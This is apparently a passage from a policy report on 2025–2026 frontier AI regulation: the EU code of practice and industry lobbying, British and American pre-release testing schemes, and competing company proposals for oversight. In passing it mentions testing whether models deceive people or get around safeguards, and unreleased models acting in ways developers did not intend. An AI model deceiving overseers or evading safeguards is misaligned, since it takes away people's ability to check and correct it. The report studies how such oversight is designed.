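The experts published three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025. After the second, a group of model developers submitted a joint paper of objections, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. It was marked confidential but is now in the German parliament's lobby register. The developers complained that the draft went beyond the Act, required too much paperwork too often, and included some measures that were impractical or would expose trade secrets.

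Their sharpest objection was to outside evaluators. The second draft would have given evaluators "grey-box" and "white-box" access, meaning a partial or full view of a model's internal workings. The companies called this "a red line" and wanted evaluators to work only through an API, a connection that lets them send the model prompts and read its answers. Their security concern was reasonable, since each additional person with access to a model's weights might leak them. Tests through an API can still be useful, because a developer can use one to offer a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

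The companies also wanted to stop outside assessors from publishing their results, arguing that publication could discourage developers from cooperating. Security is a weaker reason for this restriction, because an assessor can usually report that a model failed a test without describing how to repeat the failure.

In the position paper, the companies said a separate assessment before release seemed unnecessary if a developer had already dealt with systemic risk before and during training. But developers often add safeguards late, and nobody can test how well the final model resists misuse until it is finished. The final code kept the requirement for a full assessment before release.

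| What the companies requested after the second draft | What the final code says |
|---|---|
| Remove large-scale discrimination from the risks that every developer must assess | Removed; the four compulsory risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Describe a model's size in broad bands | Bands for business customers, but a more exact figure for the AI Office |
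| Give a general statement about testing in place of all the results | The AI Office still gets detailed results, in the model report |
| Repeat evaluations only after a material change | Update the report every six months for the most capable models, with an exception if the model has not changed |
| Drop the six-monthly checks on whether a company follows its framework, or make them yearly | Yearly |
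| Make outside evaluation optional | Required, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified |
| Limit outside evaluators to an API | No such limit, but the developer can take security into account |
| Delete the rules on storing and controlling access to weights | Kept, but a developer can use other measures that achieve the same aims |
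| Let the developer decide whether to publish evaluation results | Publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The companies were more successful in limiting how often they must report and how much the public sees than in limiting what the AI Office sees. The result is roughly the reverse of SB 53, which relies mainly on publication. Unlike SB 53, the code also requires outside evaluation before release.

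The comparison cannot prove that the position paper caused any of these changes. Many other companies, researchers and campaigners commented on the same drafts, and the experts may have had their own reasons for the changes. Despite the changes, CCIA's European office said in July 2025 that the final code imposed a disproportionate burden on AI developers.

### Who signed the code

By the start of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. Google signed reluctantly, and Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. He was particularly worried about copyright, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

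xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright chapter an overreach. So a company that had rejected two-thirds of the code's chapters accepted the one with the framework, the model report and the outside evaluators. The companies' position paper also devoted a long section to copyright, where its complaints had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Anyone who counts European lobbying as resistance to safety testing should subtract a good deal of it.

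Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that build on them. The complaint that the code went beyond the Act matches the position paper and has some basis, since the Act does not explicitly require developers to hire outside evaluators. But the Act does require evaluation and risk reduction, so Meta still had those duties after rejecting the code's particular methods.

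### Calls for delay and the Digital Omnibus

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final code appeared, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both the duties for general-purpose models, due to begin that August, and those for "high-risk" AI systems, which are products used for purposes such as hiring, lending, policing or medical care. The Commission refused the next day. Mistral announced a week after the letter that it would sign the code, so asking for a delay did not mean that a company was unable to comply.

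In November 2025 the Commission changed its mind and proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems. Its amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have begun. It postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems such as hiring tools, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people.

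The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. If a recruitment firm builds a tool on Larch's model to rank job applicants, the firm has until December 2027 to meet its new duties for that tool, but Larch must still provide its evaluations, model report and incident notices on the original schedule. The delay to Europe's AI law reported in headlines therefore has little bearing on frontier safety reporting.

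There was a practical reason to treat high-risk systems and general-purpose models differently. Companies making high-risk systems were supposed to follow detailed technical standards, which the European standards bodies were late in producing. Developers of general-purpose models had the code, although they received it only 23 days before their duties began.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year that the duties on general-purpose models were binding, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. It told signatories that it would work with them that year and would not treat them as breaking the code if they did not implement all of it immediately.

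That period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

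### Voluntary testing in Britain

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading developers have since let it test models before release. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, put AISI's funding at £80 million a year, compared with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). AISI has expertise that most governments lack, but it has no power to make a company hand over a model.

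In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cited Politico. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

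Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. It said only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the government to extend access to other countries "as quickly as possible". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would comment on the White House's request, so it is unclear whether they objected. Stan notes that earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which would give the company a strong reason to agree to a mere request.

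### The pressure for a law

The request strengthened the case for legislation. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties, listed ten gaps in Britain's rules. These included no legal right to test models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a release. The committee valued AISI's work but warned that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also does not guarantee that a company will act if AISI considers a model more dangerous than the company does.

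Ministers had been sceptical for some time. At the Labour Party conference that autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but the developer has probably not committed a crime.

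Even if Narayan was right about copyright, his argument covers only models built in Britain. The committee was worried about models that British people and businesses use, most of which come from American and Chinese companies.

In October the government had also sought some powers over those companies by tabling a late amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. If an energy company or data centre relied on an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and penalise it if it refused, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith opposed the amendment, partly because Parliament would have little time to examine it and partly because Britain depends on foreign models.

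### Would a British law cost Britain its access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the argument about dependence most fully in a BBC interview on 6 December. The day before, Metreweli had called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before commercial release, as a normal part of development. She compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too.

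Reynolds opposed making such tests a legal duty. Frontier models come mainly from the United States and China, so a British law could do little to slow their development, but it might lead developers to keep their models out of Britain. He told the BBC that the challenge would be if Britain legislated and then "lost access to the frontier models" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Britain would then lack the best tools for defending itself, while attackers elsewhere might still have them. He also said that passing a law to make the risks go away was "not as easy" as it sounded (reported in Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

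Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials feared AISI could lose the early access it already had if Britain created a regulator. A company may show a friendly research institute things that its lawyers would never let it show an enforcement agency.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries routinely do this with imported cars and medicines. But a developer might not accept the terms if the British market is too small.

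Google complained about the European code but signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted a duty to assess their models and report on them by release. This is some evidence that developers would accept similar rules in Britain, but the EU has more than six times as many people, so a developer will put up with more to sell there.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier safety law, so the delayed and withheld releases there must have had other causes, perhaps including older laws on privacy or online content. If similar causes operate in the EU, the AI Act explains only part of its 11 per cent. The figures also combine short delays with models that were never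 released in those markets, and Reynolds was mainly worried about models that were never released.

Whether Larch stayed out of Britain would depend largely on what a British law required. Larch would have little reason to stay away if it only had to send the British government a copy of the model report it already writes for the AI Office. It would find a duty to wait for British testers harder to accept, especially while the US government insists on testing first. Suppose each government wants 30 days with Larch's model. The Americans have it from 30 January, and AISI receives it on 1 March, when Larch releases it in the United States. If the law required AISI's tests before release, British customers would wait until 31 March, whereas under the voluntary system they could have the model on 1 March, before AISI had tested it.

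Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger against a compulsory testing period than against compulsory reporting. The voluntary system he was defending also did not preserve AISI's early access to Mythos 5.1, even though no British law had provoked the loss. A law might not have helped, though, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations, and Britain cannot set terms for a product that nobody is selling there.

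Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the October amendment, which would have allowed ministers to order tests. The two may differ because the amendment left it to ministers to decide when to use that power, and covered only suppliers to critical services, while Reynolds was rejecting an automatic duty for every frontier model. That difference might not do much to reassure a developer deciding whether to launch in Britain.

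Companies have continued to favour promises in Britain. Two days before the interview, King Charles hosted a summit that produced the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on the responsible development of AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text during two months of negotiations. The companies' signatures do not show whether they would accept the same commitments as law. On the same BBC programme as Reynolds, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, went much further than the companies or the government and called for a pause in AI training.

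The government instead wants an international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. If the United States joined, a developer could not escape the rules by avoiding Britain, and the two countries could agree on who tests a model first. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing domestic protections before the talks finish.

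## Why did companies split over US government testing in 2026?

The voluntary testing that British ministers were defending in December 2026 was also official American policy. President Trump had revoked Biden's order, but in the spring of 2026 his officials began drafting a testing scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI were among those who lobbied against it. Trump called off the signing for twelve days.

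### Mythos and the CAISI agreements

The administration changed course because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Knowing about such flaws can help software companies repair their products or help criminals break into them.

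Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale and shared it with the US government and, under a programme called Project Glasswing, with a small group of technology companies and financial institutions. The White House then stopped Anthropic from adding more companies, according to press accounts cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI was also restricting access to GPT-5.5, a model of nearly the same ability, but officials did not examine its plans as closely. Kahn called the arrangement an ad hoc licensing process for a single model.

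Meanwhile, more developers agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May. A developer can withdraw from such an agreement at any time. CAISI is also small. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, puts its budget at $15 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute gets several times as much. CAISI's staff may also lack the classified information, or the knowledge of advanced hacking, that the intelligence agencies have.

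### What groups asked for in May

By early May the press was reporting that the White House wanted to see powerful models before the public did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) doubted that the president had the legal authority to compel this. It suggested a voluntary testing period at CAISI, which would spare developers a public backlash if a model was found to threaten critical systems, and might help them avoid "more onerous, formal requirements". A company that disliked regulation could therefore support voluntary testing as a way to avoid stricter rules.

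Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted the formal requirements. In a letter to Trump on 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked him to give federal contracts only to developers whose models had passed an evaluation, and to require reports on cyber and weapons risks under Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Biden's officials had based their reporting rule on the same title, so the group was asking Trump to revive something very close to what he had revoked.

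Trade associations urged the government to promote "voluntary development, testing, and deployment practices" in a joint letter, which Salivio (2026) reported on 15 May in *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination*. TechNet and BSA signed it, as did groups representing community banks, chemical distributors, healthcare companies and makers of electrical equipment. Most of these groups' members will never build a model like Mythos but worry about being attacked with one. The signatories wanted sustained testing and red-teaming, and early warning of what the tests found. They also complained that overlapping rules on reporting cyber incidents were straining security teams, which may be one reason they did not ask for another mandatory scheme.

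### The order Trump did not sign

The draft order would have let developers submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials argued for weeks over who should run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been running much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, publicly suggested that the scheme would resemble the licensing of new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

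Officials had briefed the leading companies on the text, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured it. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but he postponed the signing when technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony.

Accounts of what happened rely heavily on unnamed sources. Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had reportedly told officials earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. He then warned Trump that voluntary vetting would in effect be a licensing regime and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory, Kahn wrote, citing Politico. People familiar with the matter told Semafor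 that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the signing. Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to Axios' questions, so the public knows Sacks's reasons second-hand and very little about Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation" and dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", where "doomers" are people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

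Some of the industry's complaints were narrower. One source could not see what expertise the Treasury would bring to finding flaws in AI models, and asked whether a company that gave the US government a model for 90 days could still share it with allied countries for their own tests. The second question became relevant in September, when the White House made a request about Britain's testers.

### The order he did sign

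Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) highlighted two changes from the May draft. The order cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30, and it added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies had to consult. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. If Larch plans to give its model to outside partners on 1 March, the signed order lets officials have it from 30 January. The May draft would have let them have it from 1 December, and the 14-day proposal from 15 February.

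The 30 days end when Larch gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or write widely used software. Larch and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use the model to strengthen their defences before everyone else gets it. The order does not limit how long this second stage lasts. A company that accepts the whole scheme therefore gives officials a say in who its first customers are, and could wait much longer than 30 days to reach its ordinary customers.

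The order's text, as printed in the Federal Register, is quite limited on the testing itself. Officials measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. The order leaves the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, which settled much of the argument between the agencies in favour of the intelligence side. Officials must protect the developer's secrets while they have the model, but the order does not specify what should happen if they find something alarming.

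Unlike Biden's order, Trump's order offers officials access to the models and does not require reports. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as voluntary in form but noted that it built "significant institutional architecture" for reviewing models before release.

Politico called the shorter review the industry's "latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, considered it a minor one. He pointed out that the government would still set the standards and help choose the partners, and said Sacks had "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Cooksey seems right about Sacks. Cutting the possible wait by 60 days helps a developer in a hurry, but the fear that a voluntary review will turn into a licence applies equally to a 30-day review.

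### Would a voluntary scheme stay voluntary?

On the day Trump signed his order, NetChoice, which had condemned Biden's order, said it was concerned that the scheme "will not remain voluntary" without a national law from Congress or further safeguards. It expected Trump to apply the order with a light touch, but argued that a later administration would pressure and threaten technology companies over AI, as earlier ones had over social media.

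The order's clause on mandatory licensing is a limited safeguard. It stops officials from citing the section on frontier models as their authority to require a licence, but not from using another law, and a later president could quickly rewrite the clause.

The same administration used export controls against Anthropic later that month, which showed that NetChoice was partly right, much sooner than it expected. The government could compel companies while calling its policy voluntary, as NetChoice had said. But officials already had that power and could have used it even if Trump had never signed the order, so the June episode does not show that a voluntary testing scheme leads to compulsion.

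### OpenAI's proposal: compulsory tests and no veto

On the day of the signing, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which went further than the order by proposing compulsory testing. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes.

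The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and CAISI could not block it. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI did not specify a deadline. Suppose Congress chose 30 days and Larch handed over its model on 30 January. If CAISI reported on 20 February that users could easily get round the safeguards, Larch could still release the model on 1 March, provided it published that finding and explained its decision. If CAISI's staff were too busy with two other companies' models to test Larch's, Larch could release it on 1 March without a government test.

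Khan (2026) argues that "mandatory" in OpenAI's proposal "quietly becomes closer to 'advisory.'" Her line-by-line commentary on the proposal, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows OpenAI's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits might restrain a developer in most cases, she writes, but neither can undo a biological attack. She particularly dislikes the missed-deadline rule because it makes the system weakest when CAISI is busiest, and would prefer to give CAISI a limited extension.

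OpenAI has a reasonable case for some version of the rule. An agency with $15 million a year could hold up the whole industry by being slow, and no developer can plan a launch without knowing how long the wait will be. Khan also accepts that preventing a single official from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim. The disagreement would matter less if CAISI were bigger. Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year, the sum in an early draft of the Great American AI Act. Khan doubts that even this would solve the problem, because CAISI would have to compete with developers' salaries to hire the same few experts.

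Under OpenAI's plan, the federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop. For example, there is no agreed way to measure a model's ability to improve itself, which OpenAI thinks may be the defining safety issue of the next decade.

### Anthropic's proposal: a limited power to block

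Anthropic published a stronger plan eight days later, on 10 June. The company wanted the federal government to be able to block a dangerous model, although in 2024 it had objected to letting California sue developers over poor precautions before any harm had occurred.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the company's change of position in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws that would produce evidence for later rules. Mythos supplied some of that evidence. Amodei now thinks the government should block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails to meet high safety standards, as the Federal Aviation Administration can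 ground a plane. This is consistent with Anthropic's complaint in 2024 that the field was too young for such enforcement.

The accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026), proposes less than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review. These evaluations would follow the six-month reporting schedule, and the framework sets no waiting period before each release.

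Under the framework, an agency could step in if the developer had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if the risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, ban it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

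Anthropic also offers several limits on the agency. One would stop it from acting on its own judgement of the risk, so it could not intervene if Larch and its evaluator both concluded that a model was safe enough but the agency's scientists disagreed. Another would make the agency go to court for every remedy. The framework presents the blocking power as a range of options and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter version, although Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the plan as a power to block releases "from Day 1".

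### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a third arrangement on 14 July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls for a similar standards body for AI, with a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Independent members would hold a majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

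Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the models helped with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and whether they tried to deceive people or get around safeguards. It would use benchmark scores to decide which models counted as frontier models. It would update the tests about every three months and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger was serious enough.

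Hassabis's plan would eventually be the strictest of the three companies' plans, because OpenAI's has no pass mark and Anthropic's does not require a test before each release. But Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests are reliable enough to become compulsory, and a body funded mostly by developers might delay that decision.

His plan drew public praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and even Musk. Altman had ruled out letting the tester block a release in his own blueprint six weeks earlier, so he was presumably praising the general idea. He had meanwhile suggested a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

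### What advocacy groups proposed

Groups that campaign for stricter rules wanted the government to do more of the work itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes that federal examiners test models and inspect developers continuously, much as bank supervisors work inside the largest banks. They would check whether Larch had followed its safety framework. They would also judge whether the framework was good enough, which none of the three state laws requires. Private verifiers could help once enough good ones existed, but the government would always decide for itself whether a framework was good enough.

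In an emergency, named senior officials could immediately halt the development, internal use or release of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Sexton would accept either CAISI or licensed private verifiers, as long as someone had to decide before each release whether the model was safe enough. He notes that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, did not require that decision. It only required a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

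| Plan | Who tests | How long before release | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register (June order) | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Government | Nobody, under the order itself |
| OpenAI | CAISI | A deadline set by Congress | Government | Only the developer |
| Anthropic | An independent evaluator, or perhaps later a government agency | No set period; risk reports every six months | Government or a pooled industry fund, among other options | An agency, within limits and perhaps only through a court |
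| Hassabis | A standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Up to 30 days | Mostly industry | The developer at first; later the model must pass |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal examiners, with private verifiers later | Continuous | Government, at least at first | Senior officials, for 72 hours unless they go to court |

Who pays for testing may affect the results as much as who does it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may go "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient reviewer, and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. If testers were paid from a common fund, like the one Hassabis has in mind, they would not depend on any single company, though they would still depend on the industry. Khan asks why anyone would build a market of private testers for about five developers when the government could test that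 few models itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees for now, but expects the number of models and tests to exceed what a government team could handle.

### Models that never leave the company

Most of these plans apply when a developer releases a model, but a developer can use a dangerous model for months without releasing it. Anthropic had never put Mythos, an early example, on general sale when Bloomberg reported in April that unauthorised users had gained access to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the case in its May letter to argue that checks before release were "necessary but insufficient", and also asked for incident reports on unreleased models.

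Suppose Larch finishes a powerful model in September and uses it to write code and design its successor, but sells only a weaker version to the public. Under the June order, the 30 days of access come before a release to partners, so they would never begin if Larch never shared the stronger model. OpenAI's compulsory CAISI evaluation and Hassabis's 30-day review would not apply either. Meanwhile, someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could do something its developers had not intended. A strict test before release might even encourage Larch to keep its best models in-house for longer.

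OpenAI recognises part of this problem in its blueprint, which would require separate, periodic assessments by CAISI-certified outside organisations. Early assessments would examine powerful models in internal use and how much AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic's risk reports would cover internal models that are "substantially riskier" than the ones it sells, though each developer would presumably judge which models qualified. Americans for Responsible Innovation would apply the same standards to internal and public use. It would also require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their research they had automated, and to report any major change within four business days.

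One practical argument for treating internal models differently is that a developer may train many versions of a model for each one it sells. If a government had to test every version before the developer's staff could use it, the government would need an enormous team or research would halt. Regular reports, like those California already requires, avoid this problem. But a quarterly report may arrive weeks after a model has gone into use, and it relies on the developer's own account of what the model can do.

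### From a framework to an accord

The June order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework, but the administration still had not published it in mid-October. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the administration was "regularly" preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". The complaint about the criteria was fair, but "regularly" is a strong word for the two interventions that Axios had counted by mid-July.

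The White House then took a different approach. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg attended and spoke of the need to build public confidence, and that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

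The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, as Stan reported.

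None of these commitments requires a company to show a model to the government or to finish any test before a release. If Larch had signed, it could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next morning, a month before its minimum standards were due. The accord is therefore much weaker than the proposals OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis each made in the summer. It was also the year's first federal scheme that both supporters and opponents of the May draft publicly signed.

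### Why they disagreed

Beliefs about safety explain some of the split. According to Kahn, Sacks thinks almost any federal regulation will harm American innovation and help China. Trump gave much the same reason for postponing the order. Amodei thinks biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks that Mythos revealed. Anthropic had limited sales of Mythos before any rule required it to, which suggests it took the danger seriously.

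Anthropic and OpenAI were already holding back their strongest models and sharing models with the government, so the draft order's voluntary review would mostly have formalised what they were doing. A rival that planned to release its next model to everyone as soon as it was ready had more to lose from a 90-day review, even an optional one, if refusing would look irresponsible. This may be why Meta and xAI objected, though neither company has confirmed it. Critics also accuse the large developers of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out, but that accusation fits the summer proposals better than a voluntary order.

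General opposition to testing does not explain Musk's behaviour very well. His company had signed a testing agreement with CAISI about two weeks before he called Trump, he praised Hassabis's plan in July, and SpaceX signed the accord in September. He may have objected to something particular in the draft, such as the 90 days or the role of the intelligence agencies, or he may have changed his mind.

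Some companies may have wanted any clear rule in place of improvised decisions. In the spring, the White House had already been deciding who could use Mythos, without any published rule, and every developer of a similar model could expect the same treatment. This explains the companies' plans better than the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, which Hassabis told Axios were "a bit of a wake-up call". The restrictions cannot have prompted the other two plans, because OpenAI published its blueprint ten days before them and Anthropic published its framework two days before them. Hassabis had been seeking support for his own idea for months.

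The companies' views on state law help distinguish these motives. A developer that mainly wants one predictable rule should want Congress to override state laws. OpenAI does, although people who spoke to Semafor said that in May it was also promoting state laws with the White House's consent. In its framework, Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework itself. That position could leave Anthropic subject to several sets of rules for years, so it is better evidence that the company believes in regulation than support for a voluntary review would be.

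Companies also had reason to expect stricter rules if they resisted every proposal. In May, more than 60 of Trump's prominent supporters, including Steve Bannon, urged him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, found that 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing and 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. Given that support, a company might well prefer to help write the rules, whatever it thought of the danger.

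Anthropic's later conduct makes it harder to argue that the company was sincere. If Hashim is right that the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October was weak, the company asked Congress for less than it had in its June framework. It may have wanted a bill that could pass, or it may have become less keen on a strong regulator after dealing with the government over its own models that summer.

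## What does safety reporting cost a developer?

The plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis published in 2026 would each have given developers more work, so all three presumably thought developers could manage it. Trade associations still object to the burden.

A developer's staff write a safety framework and a report on each model, and its engineers run the tests that the report describes. If the rule requires an audit, an outside firm examines the company's records, and employees spend time helping it. Lawyers read each document before it goes out. When several governments want reports, staff may have to repeat some of this work. A report can also harm a developer if a rival or a spy learns from it.

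### What developers already do

The cost of a safety reporting rule is only what it adds to what a developer would have spent anyway. If a developer would have tested its model for bioweapons risks without the rule, a requirement to report the results adds only the cost of writing them up and submitting them.

| Work | What leading developers already do voluntarily | What a rule adds |
|---|---|---|
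| Safety framework | Publish one, as companies pledged in Seoul in 2024 | Compulsory topics, and penalties for breaking the framework |
| Testing | Red-team their own models; five let CAISI test them too | Little under SB 53, which prescribes no test; more under the EU code, which usually requires outside evaluators |
| Outside audit | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | A yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
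| Legal review | Review what they choose to publish | Review of every filing, with penalties for mistakes |
| Several filings | Share models or results with testers they choose | Separate forms, deadlines and contacts |
| Secrecy | Decide what outsiders see | Officials see things the company would not publish |

This way of counting probably understates the cost of the rules a little. Some companies may have started their voluntary work because they expected a law, in which case part of the cost of that work is due to the law. A developer can also drop a voluntary practice in a bad year. A legal duty removes that option, which has value to the company even if it never uses it.

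How expensive a law looks also depends on which government legislated first. Larch could cheaply send Britain a copy of its European model report, but if Britain had legislated first, its law would have looked like the expensive one.

### The published estimates

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that proposed the 2024 reporting rule, estimated in the Federal Register that it would require 5,000 hours of work a year "aggregated across all new respondents". It did not explain how it reached that figure or convert it into money. It thought the hours too few to change the cost estimates for its wider programme of industrial surveys, which would have included the AI reports.

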